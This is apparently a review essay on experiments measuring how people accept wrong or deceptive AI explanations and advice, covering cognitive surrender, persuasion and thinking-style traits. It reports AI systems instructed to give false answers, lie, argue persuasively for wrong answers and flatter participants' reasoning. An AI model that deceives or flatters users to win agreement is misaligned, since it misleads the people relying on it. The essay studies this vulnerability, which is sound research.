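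The researchers classed such explanations as logically valid, meaning that if the explanation is true, the verdict must be right. In an invalid explanation, the verdict doesn't follow. For example, GPT-3 supported a false headline that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay by describing a photograph of a dead man with Cheney's name in the caption. The researchers called an explanation honest if it supported a correct verdict, however badly. Half of the honest explanations were invalid, including the one about Newsmax, and so were half of the deceptive ones.

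Participants believed false headlines less after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). The preprint's statement that invalid explanations "did significantly increase" belief is a slip, since the coefficient is negative, the heading above the passage says "decrease", and the conference paper reports lower belief. For true headlines, validity made almost no difference. The coefficients imply average ratings of 2.48 after valid deceptive explanations and 2.46 after invalid ones.

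The result for false headlines suggests that people notice when a conclusion doesn't follow, and Danry and colleagues take it as a reason to teach logic. But people may have rated the headlines with invalid explanations lower because those headlines were far-fetched. The researchers did not write a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline. According to the list of materials in the preprint, 4 of the 11 false headlines had valid deceptive explanations and 7 had invalid ones. The invalid group includes Cheney's hanging, a Nobel Peace Prize for Anthony Fauci and Michelle Obama's divorce. The valid group includes Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook and delete it, which is easier to believe.

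It is also unclear whose ratings this analysis includes. According to the text, it covers only ratings made with explanations, of which there were about 6,000. But the table lists 11,780 ratings, the total for everyone who rated headlines. If the table is right, almost half of these ratings came from people who never saw an explanation, and any difference in how those people rated the two groups of headlines must come from the headlines themselves.

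Validity is also a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. In the Musk case, GPT-3's explanation mostly repeated that Musk had offered to buy Facebook. The researchers counted this as valid because a repeated claim follows from itself, but a careful reader would reject it as circular. A better test of reflection would give each headline three explanations: a sound one, one with a visible gap in its reasoning and one with an invented fact. If the theory of reflection is right, high CRT scorers should outperform low scorers mainly on the explanations with a gap. Danry and colleagues tested CRT scores and validity separately, so we can't tell from their results whether reflective people were more sensitive to bad logic.

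An invalid explanation resembles the empty reason in the photocopier experiment. Danry and colleagues cite a 2019 study of "placebic" explanations by Malin Eiband and colleagues as some evidence that empty reasons also work when AI systems give them. In their own results, Danry and colleagues found no sign that invalid explanations made people more likely to believe false headlines, but people doubted true headlines whether the explanation was valid or not. People may need less of a reason to doubt a headline than to believe a strange one.

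### Trust, knowledge and a missing result

Trust in the AI system was a much stronger predictor than CRT scores. When the system gave a false verdict without an explanation, belief in false headlines rose by 0.81 points for people with average trust and by 1.16 points for people one standard deviation more trusting. Adding an explanation hardly changed this effect of trust. Correct verdicts widened the gap between trusting people's belief in true and false headlines by 0.13 points more than they widened other people's. False verdicts narrowed trusting people's gap by 0.45 points, so the harm outweighed the benefit when the system was wrong half the time.

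Participants answered questions about their trust in the system's ability, benevolence and integrity at the end, so it is unclear whether trust led them to believe its verdicts or believing the verdicts led them to trust it. Someone who had accepted 20 verdicts would probably rate the system as more able than someone who had caught several mistakes.

Participants also rated how much they knew about each topic. Deceptive explanations took away most of the advantage that people who felt knowledgeable had in judging false headlines, but did not make them more gullible than others. After honest explanations, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines 0.18 points less than others did. After deceptive explanations, they believed them 0.05 points less. Danry and colleagues therefore overstate the danger when they say that people who considered themselves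 knowledgeable may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines (a coefficient of 0.18, p = 0.02). Participants also rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, and a detailed explanation may itself make a reader feel well informed.

The study provides no evidence about whether people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, are easier or harder to mislead. The methods sections of both versions list need for cognition among the traits the researchers analysed, but neither version reports a result for it. The researchers may never have measured it, since the description of the survey mentions only the CRT and the trust questions.

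### Invented predictions about oneself

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) included need for cognition in an experiment on predictions that had no basis. The 238 participants gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. They then read three predictions about their future as investors, supposedly derived from astrology, their personality and an AI system's analysis of their play, but the researchers had prepared all three in advance. Half of the participants read that they were rational investors who would do well, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do badly.

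The AI version began, "Within the digital echo of your actions, AI sifts through the noise". This is close to a pseudo-profound statement, and it doesn't explain how the system reached its forecast. People still found it rather convincing. In the statistical model's baseline group, which received a flattering AI forecast, validity ratings averaged 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality test scored about the same as AI. Unflattering forecasts were rated 1.19 points lower than flattering ones, so whether the forecast was flattering mattered more than its supposed source.

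Lee and colleagues expected analytic people to find the AI prediction more credible than the one from astrology. They measured analytic thinking by combining the four-item CRT-2 and the six-item need for cognition scale into a single score. People who scored one point higher rated the AI prediction's validity 0.13 points higher on average (interval −0.01 to 0.26), or about 0.19 points per standard deviation of the score (1.44 points). If anything, then, analytic people found the invented prediction more convincing. They rated its reliability and usefulness about the same as other people did, and the study found no clear evidence that they treated AI differently from astrology.

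Combining the two measures makes the result hard to interpret. The researchers standardised each one and added them. The standard deviation of such a sum depends on the correlation r between its parts:

$$\sqrt{2 + 2r} = 1.44 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.04$$

People who enjoyed thinking did hardly any better on the CRT in this sample, so the combined score mixes two nearly unrelated traits. If reflection made people more sceptical and need for cognition made them more accepting, the effects could cancel out. Lee and colleagues don't report separate results, so the study can't rule out an effect of either trait.

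Believing the prediction also wasn't necessarily a mistake. An analytic person who is told that she makes decisions by reason more than emotion may accept this because it's true of her. Horoscopes work partly in the same way, as did the identical personality sketches that Forer's students accepted. A study that included some real predictions, based on how people had played, could test whether analytic people recognise them better.

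Paranormal belief predicted people's ratings better than thinking style did. People one standard deviation higher in paranormal belief rated the AI prediction's validity about 0.4 points higher, and a positive attitude to AI made a similar difference. Receptivity to pseudo-profound statements correlates with paranormal belief, so it might also predict who is impressed by a phrase like "digital echo", but the researchers did not measure it. People who believed the AI prediction also tended to believe the astrological one, which Lee and colleagues see as a sign that people approach AI somewhat superstitiously. But all three predictions gave a person the same forecast after different introductions, so someone who agreed with one had good reason to agree with the others.

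### Explanations written to sound expert

GPT-3's explanations may have been easier to doubt because they were clumsier than a newer model's. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, used the more recent Llama 3.3 to write explanations for right and wrong answers to exam questions in fields from medicine to mathematics. They varied the kind of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout. Smaller models checked that each explanation followed its instructions, and another model predicted how much people would trust it, so the researchers could remove those with the lowest predicted trust. Each of the 205 participants then saw 40 questions, each with an AI answer and explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong.

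Fan and colleagues conclude that people trusted the explanations of wrong answers almost as much as those of right ones. Average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, but only in the roughly 65% of cases where people said they had relied on the explanation. Across all questions, the figures were 4.38 and 4.75. When people said they had relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Selecting cases by what people relied on hides some of their ability to tell the two kinds of explanation apart, because someone who notices a mistake may well say she used her own knowledge.

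The study did not measure cognitive reflection or need for cognition. It did compare people by education, age and prior trust in AI, and the results show how easy it is to confuse discernment with scepticism. On average, people with a master's degree rated explanations of right answers 4.95 and explanations of wrong answers 4.38, while people with doctorates rated them 4.87 and 4.31. Fan and colleagues describe less educated people as more vulnerable, but their ratings for explanations of wrong answers were hardly higher, at between 4.37 and 4.53. The most educated people differed from the average participant mainly in trusting explanations of right answers more, which made them more discerning but not much more sceptical.

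People who trusted AI most at the start rated explanations of wrong answers 4.6, somewhat above average, and the researchers also count them among the most vulnerable. But they rated explanations of right answers 5.78, a gap of 1.18 points, which is about three times the average gap of 0.37. By these figures, they were lenient but unusually good at telling the two kinds of explanation apart. They were still at risk, because someone who acts on any explanation rated above 4 would act on many explanations of wrong answers.

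Wrong answers were most convincing when written in the style of a sober expert. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every field, and a neutral tone usually did better than flattery or sympathy. Being good at ignoring grand language would therefore help little, since the most effective explanations didn't use any.

The field and difficulty of the question mattered more than most personal characteristics. In mathematics and logic, trust averaged 4.98 for right answers and 3.95 for wrong ones. In biology and medicine, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones, at 5.10 versus 4.76. On easy questions, people trusted wrong explanations 1.29 points less than right ones, while on hard questions they trusted them slightly more. This fits the expectation that people catch faulty reasoning more easily than false facts, so reflection is most likely to help with reasoning problems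 and least likely to help with news or medical facts.

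## Who adopts a chatbot's wrong answer to a reasoning problem?

If reflection helps most when people can find a mistake by thinking, it should help with puzzles like the one about the sourdough starter. Shaw and Nave used such puzzles in three experiments, reported in a January 2026 preprint. Participants chose whether to ask a chatbot, so the experiments show who asks, who accepts a wrong answer and who ends up with the right one. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking asked less often and were right more often when the chatbot was wrong, but once they had asked, they weren't clearly less likely to accept a wrong answer.

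### An optional chatbot that is often wrong

Everyone solved seven CRT-style problems, reworded so that fewer people would recognise them. Participants with access to AI could open a chat with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, on each problem. It had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short rationale. On the lily-pad problem, the tempting wrong answer would be day 24. Unlike the AI in Jones and colleagues' study, the chatbot wasn't meant to persuade people over several turns, and they could ignore it.

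In Study 1, 359 people worked on reasoning problems in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they gave the AI's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

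The averages understate the effect on people who asked, because they include all the problems on which nobody opened the chat. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall, but people saw them on only 52.8% of the problems where the chatbot was wrong. If an unopened chat makes no difference, the loss when people did open it was

$$\frac{45.8 - 31.5}{0.528} \approx 27 \text{ points}$$

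The same calculation gives a gain of about 46 points from opening the chat when the AI was right.

The 27-point increase in wrong answers is a better measure of harm than the 79.8% rate of following the chatbot. For every 100 times people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they gave its answer about 80 times, but they made only about 27 more mistakes than if they had worked alone. Many who followed the chatbot would have given the same tempting answer without it.

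Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence in their answers was 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without a chatbot. Their accuracy rose by much less, from 45.8% to about 51%, assuming the chatbot was right and wrong equally often. Confidence wasn't clearly lower among people whose chatbot was wrong more often.

### What "cognitive surrender" means

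Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, by which they mean adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. The concept is part of a theory that adds a "System 3", artificial cognition outside the brain, to the quick System 1 and effortful System 2 of dual-process theory. They distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator to split a restaurant bill. Asking a chatbot who owes what and paying without checking the answer would be surrender.

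The experiments measure surrender more crudely than the definition suggests. When people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender if they followed its answer, and as offloading if they overrode it and solved the problem. But a final answer doesn't show how much scrutiny came before it. Someone who spends two minutes checking the case for day 24 and finds it convincing still counts as surrendering. The offloading group also includes anyone who opens the chat, ignores it and works out day 47 alone, even though they delegated nothing to the chatbot.

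Across all three studies, 73.2% of these cases counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but gave a different wrong one.

### Asking, following and being right

After the puzzles, participants answered five questions on need for cognition and three on trust in AI, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. The table gives the Study 1 results as odds ratios per standard deviation of each trait, with 95% intervals in brackets.

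| Trait | Opening the chat | Following a wrong answer once open | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.65 (0.45–0.93) | 0.74 (0.36–1.51) | 1.86 (1.26–2.75) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (0.48–1.02) | 0.23 (0.12–0.44) | 1.96 (1.33–2.88) |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 (1.14–2.35) | 3.47 (1.79–6.73) | 0.36 (0.24–0.54) |

People with a higher need for cognition asked the AI less often and were more accurate when it was wrong, but those who did ask were not reliably less likely to follow its wrong answers. People with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to follow a wrong answer and were more accurate. They may also have asked less often, though that result could be due to chance. People with higher trust in AI asked more often, followed wrong answers more often and were less accurate.

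Shaw and Nave describe the last column as accuracy on problems where the AI was wrong. But their models also tested whether each trait changed the gap in accuracy between problems where the AI was right and those where it was wrong, and the paper doesn't make clear which of the two coefficients the column reports. If it reports the effect on the gap, 1.86 could partly mean that people who enjoy thinking gained less from correct answers, which would not be an advantage.

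How could need for cognition improve accuracy without making people harder to mislead? When the AI is wrong, a person can still get the right answer by solving the problem without asking, or by asking, rejecting the AI's answer and then finding the right one:

$$P(\text{right}) = (1 - c)\,s + c\,(1 - f)\,k$$

Here c is the chance that someone opens the chat, s the chance that they solve the problem alone, f the chance that they follow the wrong answer, and k the chance that they find the right answer if they reject the wrong one. With rounded figures from the experiments (c = 0.53, s = 0.46, f = 0.80 and k = 0.74), the formula gives 29%, close to the 31.5% that Shaw and Nave observed.

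For someone whose need for cognition is one standard deviation higher, the odds ratio of 0.65 lowers the chance of opening the chat to about 0.42. If she also solves 52% of such problems alone, as the correlation of 0.22 in Frederick's data would roughly imply, her accuracy rises to 36%. She still follows the wrong answer 80% of the time when she asks, but she does better because she relies on herself more often and is slightly better at the puzzles.

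Looking only at people who opened the chat can also hide resistance. Someone who enjoys thinking may ask for help only when she is stuck, which leaves her in a poor position to judge the answer. She may therefore follow it as often as a person who asks about everything, including problems he could easily have checked. An experiment that showed everyone the AI's answer would avoid this problem. Shaw argues for the optional chatbot. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, quotes him as saying that showing people an AI-generated answer is not the same as letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. The optional chatbot is closer to everyday use, but it makes the effects of traits harder to isolate.

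The interval for following is wide (0.36 to 1.51), so Study 1's results are consistent with need for cognition either cutting the odds of following a wrong answer by more than half or raising them.

Shaw and Nave also measured need for closure, a preference for firm answers over uncertainty. It made no clear difference to how often people asked the AI or how accurate they were, but higher scorers were more likely to adopt its answer after asking (odds ratio 2.11). The interval runs from 1.05 to 4.25, so this could easily be a chance finding.

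### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, 485 people had access to the chatbot on every problem but one, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. Time pressure lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the problem without a chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. It had little effect on how often people opened the chat (49.9% of problems, compared with 53.9% without a time limit) or followed a wrong answer (72.3% versus 74.6%).

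Among people who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. Under time pressure, they solved 71.3% of the problems when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People who used it once or never solved 34.0%. When the chatbot was right, using it could more than make up for the lack of time.

In Study 2, trust again predicted who used the chatbot and who followed its answers. Neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence clearly predicted either. The result for fluid intelligence may differ from Study 1's because Study 1 measured how often people followed wrong answers, while this analysis seems to combine right and wrong ones. A trait that helps people tell the two apart could lead them to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, with no effect on how often they follow the chatbot overall.

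Shaw and Nave also report that people who used the chatbot at least twice had a lower need for cognition than the rest (an average of 3.36 against 3.57). Their p-value, below one in a billion, is much too small. The test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom, but it can't have more degrees of freedom than participants, so it seems to have treated every problem as a separate person. Each person had seven problems, and dividing the test statistic by the square root of 7 lowers it from 6.2 to about 2.3. That is still some evidence of a difference, but their regression analysis of chatbot use found only a weak trend (p = 0.10).

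Study 3 tested whether money and immediate feedback would make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. The table shows how many problems people solved.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
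| Money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With money and feedback, people overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% without. They also followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not just become suspicious of the chatbot. If we count right answers followed as hits and wrong answers followed as false alarms, d′, a measure of discernment, rises from about 0.3 to 1.2. This is a large improvement, though the comparison is rough because people chose when to ask the chatbot.

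Wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by 18.7 points among people given money and feedback, compared with 11.7 points among the others. The people given money and feedback did much better on the puzzles without a chatbot, so their accuracy had more room to fall. The difference between these losses is uncertain because the figures without a chatbot rest on one problem per person. Still, Shaw and Nave's conclusion that money and feedback reduce surrender is better supported by what people did with the answers they saw than by how much a wrong chatbot lowered their scores.

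The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from the effect of feedback. They could work differently, since payment gives people a reason to check, while feedback also shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes. Feedback might matter more for someone who already enjoys checking.

### What the pooled results add

Shaw and Nave combined the studies with a small online version of Study 1, giving 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. The odds of a correct answer were 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They write that correct responding was "over 16 times greater", which misreads the odds ratio, a common mistake. In Study 1, people solved 2.25 times as many problems when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

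The researchers measured each trait's role in two ways. The first is how much the trait widens or narrows the gap between people's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. The second covers only cases in which people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, and compares the odds that they adopted its answer with the odds that they overrode it and solved the problem.

| Trait | Accuracy gap between right and wrong AI | Surrender against successful override |
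|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 0.46 (0.33–0.64) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.69 (0.57–0.83) | 0.37 (0.26–0.51) |
| Trust in AI | 2.81 (2.36–3.34) | 4.36 (2.95–6.46) |

For someone with average scores, the gap is the odds ratio of 16. It falls to about 13 for someone one standard deviation higher in need for cognition and about 11 for someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence. It rises to about 45 for someone one standard deviation more trusting. All of these gaps would look smaller in percentage points.

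In the pooled analysis, need for cognition seems to protect people who consult the chatbot, although it had no reliable effect on following in Study 1. The two results are compatible because the pooled estimate of 0.46 lies inside the wide Study 1 interval. The pooled estimate comes from far more people, some of whom had money and feedback to encourage them. It also measures something slightly different, because it leaves out people who rejected the AI's answer but then gave another wrong one. A successful override therefore requires solving the problem as well as doubting the chatbot, so anything associated with being good at puzzles will predict success on this measure, even if it has no effect on doubt.

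Press accounts go slightly beyond the data. Dolan writes that people who enjoy deep thinking recognised and rejected the wrong outputs more often. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially*, an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, similarly describes analytical people as more likely to notice that something is wrong. The pooled result makes this plausible for need for cognition, but nobody measured what people noticed.

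Neither pooled measure can show discernment, the ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones. Someone who never opens the chat does equally well whether the AI is right or wrong, so she appears fully protected on the first measure, even though she also misses the help of right answers. Someone who opens it, distrusts every answer and is good at puzzles does very well on the second. To test discernment, Shaw and Nave would need to show how each trait relates to following right answers as well as wrong ones.

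The results for fluid intelligence hint at this. In Study 2, people who scored higher followed the AI about as often overall as others did. If they followed fewer wrong answers, as in Study 1, they must have followed more right ones. But that inference combines results from two different groups of people, and the chatbot data could settle the matter directly.

### Resisting the AI or solving the puzzle

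The experiments can't show whether people with high CRT scores resist a wrong chatbot, because they used CRT problems as the task and didn't give participants a separate version to measure reflection. Shaw and Nave write in their introduction that people lower in cognitive reflection are more likely to surrender, but the traits they tested were need for cognition, need for closure, fluid intelligence and trust. Danry and colleagues did measure CRT scores separately, and found that higher scores gave no clear protection against false verdicts on headlines.

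The choice of task also makes it hard to separate resistance to AI from skill at solving the puzzles. Someone who has already worked out that the answer is day 47 can reject a chatbot's answer of day 24 without any special ability to resist AI. People with higher fluid intelligence solve more of these puzzles, so we'd expect them to override more wrong answers even if they had no particular attitude to chatbots.

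To find out whether a trait matters apart from skill at the puzzles, researchers would have to compare people who solve them equally well without help. Studies 2 and 3 gave each person only one unaided problem, which is far too few to measure anyone's skill. Giving people a separate set of unaided problems beforehand would solve this. It would also help if the chatbot sometimes gave a wrong answer that hardly anyone thinks of, such as day 40 for the lily pads. If people accepted that too, their own intuition couldn't be the reason.

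Effort could also explain some of the trait results. Someone who wants to finish quickly may copy answers from the chat, rush through the intelligence test and report disliking hard thinking. In Study 1, the traits were only weakly related to one another (correlations between −0.19 and 0.18), which makes it less likely that effort alone explains all of these results.

As in Danry and colleagues' study, participants rated their trust in AI only at the end. In Study 3, about half had already seen feedback on their answers, which may have lowered trust among those who caught the chatbot making mistakes. The large odds ratios may therefore overstate how well trust measured beforehand would predict surrender.

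### When deferring makes sense

Shaw and Nave write that surrender, or following a chatbot without checking, "is not inherently irrational", because the best policy can be to defer to a system that is usually better than you. Wharton Executive Education makes the same point about structured tasks in which AI is more accurate than people.

If the chatbot was right half the time, a person who copied every answer would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the 45.8% that people scored alone in Study 1. In Study 3, participants who were offered neither money nor feedback solved 49.6% of the problems with a chatbot available and 42.4% without one, so even an unreliable chatbot helped the average participant somewhat. Participants who were offered both solved 63.3% with a chatbot and 64.2% without one, so people who were trying hard gained nothing from it overall.

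Participants also had reason to expect better than 50%. The chatbot was wrong so often only because of the hidden instructions, and people in the first two studies received no feedback that would have revealed its errors. Someone who has found ChatGPT reliable on school maths can reasonably trust it on a puzzle about lily pads, even if she loses a point for it. A high rate of following wrong answers shows that people are vulnerable to a faulty chatbot, but not that they were careless.

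Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to get around this problem. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the language model they used almost always got such questions wrong. Participants could also decline to answer, an option that Shaw and Nave had not studied.

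In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the third, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. A reward of 10 cents for each correct answer and a penalty of 10 cents for each wrong one raised accuracy with AI to 17%, and people asked for advice slightly less often (on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4). In a later experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people without a reward declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

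Participants couldn't have known in advance that the advice was usually wrong, which weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that deferring to it can't have been sensible. The researchers also found that some leading models often got most of the questions right, so a person used to those models would expect useful advice. The stronger evidence of poor judgement is that few people said they didn't know, even when a wrong answer cost them money.

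These results support Shaw and Nave's finding that access to a faulty AI makes people less accurate and more confident, and extend it from reasoning to factual knowledge. They do not measure who is most affected. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of Shaw and Nave's experiments, so their trait results rest on one preprint.

### Why people open the chat

In Study 1, need for cognition most clearly affected whether people asked the chatbot at all, so it matters why people ask. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 498 American adults four short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist, with a chatbot available. People used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do such tasks, chose AI for 33%.

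One reason seems to be that people expect AI to save more time than it does. In a second study, they predicted that it would save 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8. On the easier tasks, people were 10 seconds slower with AI, mainly because they had to write a prompt. In a third study, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. Using AI may therefore be partly a habit, and enjoying thinking might not prevent it.

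The difference between predicted and actual use remained when Yu and colleagues adjusted for need for cognition. This doesn't show whether people who enjoy thinking open the chat less often, because a trait can affect how much people use AI without explaining why they underestimate their use. Yu and colleagues also report that need for cognition "positively predicts" expected time savings, but interpret this to mean that people less willing to think expect to save more time. Unless they reversed the scale, a positive coefficient means the opposite.

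How people see their own ability may also affect whether they accept advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make personal finance decisions with an AI system that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. People who considered themselves financial experts accepted more of the advice when the system sometimes withheld it, while people who didn't tended to accept less. The researchers think that withholding advice spares self-declared experts the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against their own. Because all of the advice was sound, the experiment can't show who would have rejected bad advice.

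## Does need for cognition protect people in a conversation with a persuasive AI?

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoy thinking did better partly because they asked the chatbot less often. Jones and colleagues removed that option by giving everyone an AI system that tried to persuade them. People with a higher need for cognition gave in slightly less often. But the published analysis doesn't show whether they resisted wrong arguments in particular or were harder to persuade in general.

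### What a conversation adds

Unlike a written explanation, an AI system in a conversation can respond to a person's doubts. If she explains why she doubts a claim, the system can answer her objection, try another argument or compliment her reasoning. She can also question it until it contradicts itself, so a conversation could help her judgement as well as harm it.

An AI system's persuasiveness seems to depend a good deal on how much information it can supply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on UK policy in text chats. The AI systems changed opinions more than any group of human persuaders, including champion debaters. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers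 limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its 4.1-percentage-point lead over debaters who had practised against it.

### Five conversations with an advisor

Policy questions have no answer key, so these results can't show whether anyone was misled. Jones and colleagues used 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Students got 49% right, about what guessing would give. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The advisor was GPT-4.5 or, in the last experiment, GPT-5. The researchers told it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie.

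In the first four conversations, the AI built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted its answer.

| Experiment | People | Feedback after each answer | AI always right before | AI right half the time before | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
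| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 adults online | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The fifth question differed between experiments. In Experiments 1 and 2, it was a question the person felt very unsure about, and the AI was right about half the time. In Experiment 3, it was the question the person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. In Experiment 4, people were again confident, but half of them were wrong.

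Without feedback, people took no account of the AI's record. In Experiment 3, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of people to abandon a correct answer they had felt sure of. The figure in Experiment 2 was 89%, but people there were nearly guessing, and people who are nearly guessing often change their answer when asked again. Jones and colleagues estimated that 40% would have switched by chance on the similar questions in Experiment 1, compared with about 3% in Experiment 3.

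Feedback cut the consistently wrong assistant's success at misleading people from 48% to 21%, but it raised the success of the assistant with a perfect record from 38% to 67%. People who had learned that the AI was reliable were easier to mislead when it argued for something false.

Another 217 students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message stating the AI's answer. In the final round, 17% adopted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The message contained no reasons, so this gap combines the effect of an explanation with the effect of being able to discuss it. A group that read a fixed argument would have separated these effects.

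In Experiment 4, some people argued with another participant instead of the AI. In first conversations where the two sides disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors 50% of the time. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' account of why AI systems persuade.

Flattery was also associated with success. The odds that someone adopted the AI's answer were 1.8 times as high when it praised their reasoning, after adjustment for its other tactics. Praise in the AI's first message also predicted success, even after adjustment for how the person had opened the conversation, which suggests that the AI wasn't only praising people who had started to agree with it. Flattery can't be essential, though, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive when it used flattery in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

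Sometimes the AI conceded. GPT-4.5 did so in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5. Good questioning by participants can't explain all of GPT-4.5's concessions, because about a fifth of them, across all the questions, came in its first message. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, but the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then.

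### Who gave in less?

After the conversations in the first three experiments, participants filled in a 30-item questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Its ten subscales, of three statements each, include self-control, liking for advertising and need for cognition. Jones and colleagues pooled all the cases in which the AI had disagreed with a participant's first answer, and adjusted for the participant's initial confidence and whether the AI was right.

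People who scored one standard deviation higher on the whole questionnaire adopted the AI's answer 3.9 percentage points more often. Need for cognition accounted for most of this difference. People one standard deviation higher in need for cognition adopted the AI's answer 3.9 points less often, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 6.6 points (calculated from the p-value of .005). Their confidence also moved 3.6 points less towards the AI's answer, on a scale where 100 points is a swing from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other.

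With ten subscales, one could easily look important by chance. Correcting for this in effect multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, which leaves a clear result for confidence (p = .009) and a borderline one for changes of answer (p = .054). None of the preregistered hypotheses concerned traits, which is another reason for caution. Within single experiments, the questionnaire as a whole predicted persuasion only weakly and inconsistently, but the estimates were similar in size each time, so the smaller experiments may just have had too few people.

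The need-for-cognition measure has two weaknesses. All three of its statements describe a dislike of thinking, such as preferring tasks that require little thought, so someone who tends to agree with any statement will score low and may agree with the AI for the same reason. This tendency can't fully explain the link between low scores and persuasion, because agreeing also raises scores on most of the other subscales, which predicted persuasion less well. Participants also answered after five rounds with the AI, and having just lost several arguments could have made them less keen on hard thinking.

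Jones and colleagues suggest that people had to work through fluent, information-dense arguments to resist the AI, and that those low in need for cognition were less willing to make the effort. This explanation would be more convincing if the association were found only in conversations. But the analysis appears to include the students, about a third of the total, who saw only a one-line hint and so had no argument to work through. Comparing them with the students who talked to the AI would show whether enjoying thinking helps people deal with arguments or just makes them slower to change their minds.

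### Resisting wrong arguments or all arguments?

Adjusting for whether the AI was right doesn't settle this question, because the adjustment assumes that need for cognition has the same effect when the AI is right as when it is wrong. The paper doesn't report the interaction between need for cognition and truth, which would show whether the effect differs.

The 3.9 points are therefore an average over right and wrong arguments. From the design of the three experiments, the AI was wrong in about 60% of the disagreements, so the two separate effects must roughly satisfy

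$$0.6\,e_{\text{wrong}} + 0.4\,e_{\text{right}} = 3.9$$

where each e is the drop in persuasion, in percentage points, per standard deviation of need for cognition. Very different combinations fit:

| Possible pattern | Drop when the AI is wrong | Drop when the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Equal resistance to everything | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Resistance only to wrong arguments | 6.5 | 0 |
| Resistance to wrong arguments, more openness to right ones | 8.5 | −3.0 |

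The first pattern is blanket scepticism, which would help people very little if the AI is right half the time. The elaboration likelihood model predicts the last pattern if the right answers also came with the stronger arguments.

Nothing published favours one of these patterns over the others. The researchers have released their data, so someone could test the interaction, but the result might not be decisive. The 6.5-point difference in the second pattern would be only a little over twice its standard error, by a rough calculation from the uncertainty of the pooled estimate. A clear test would need more people and preferably a longer questionnaire beforehand.

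### Being sure of one's own answer

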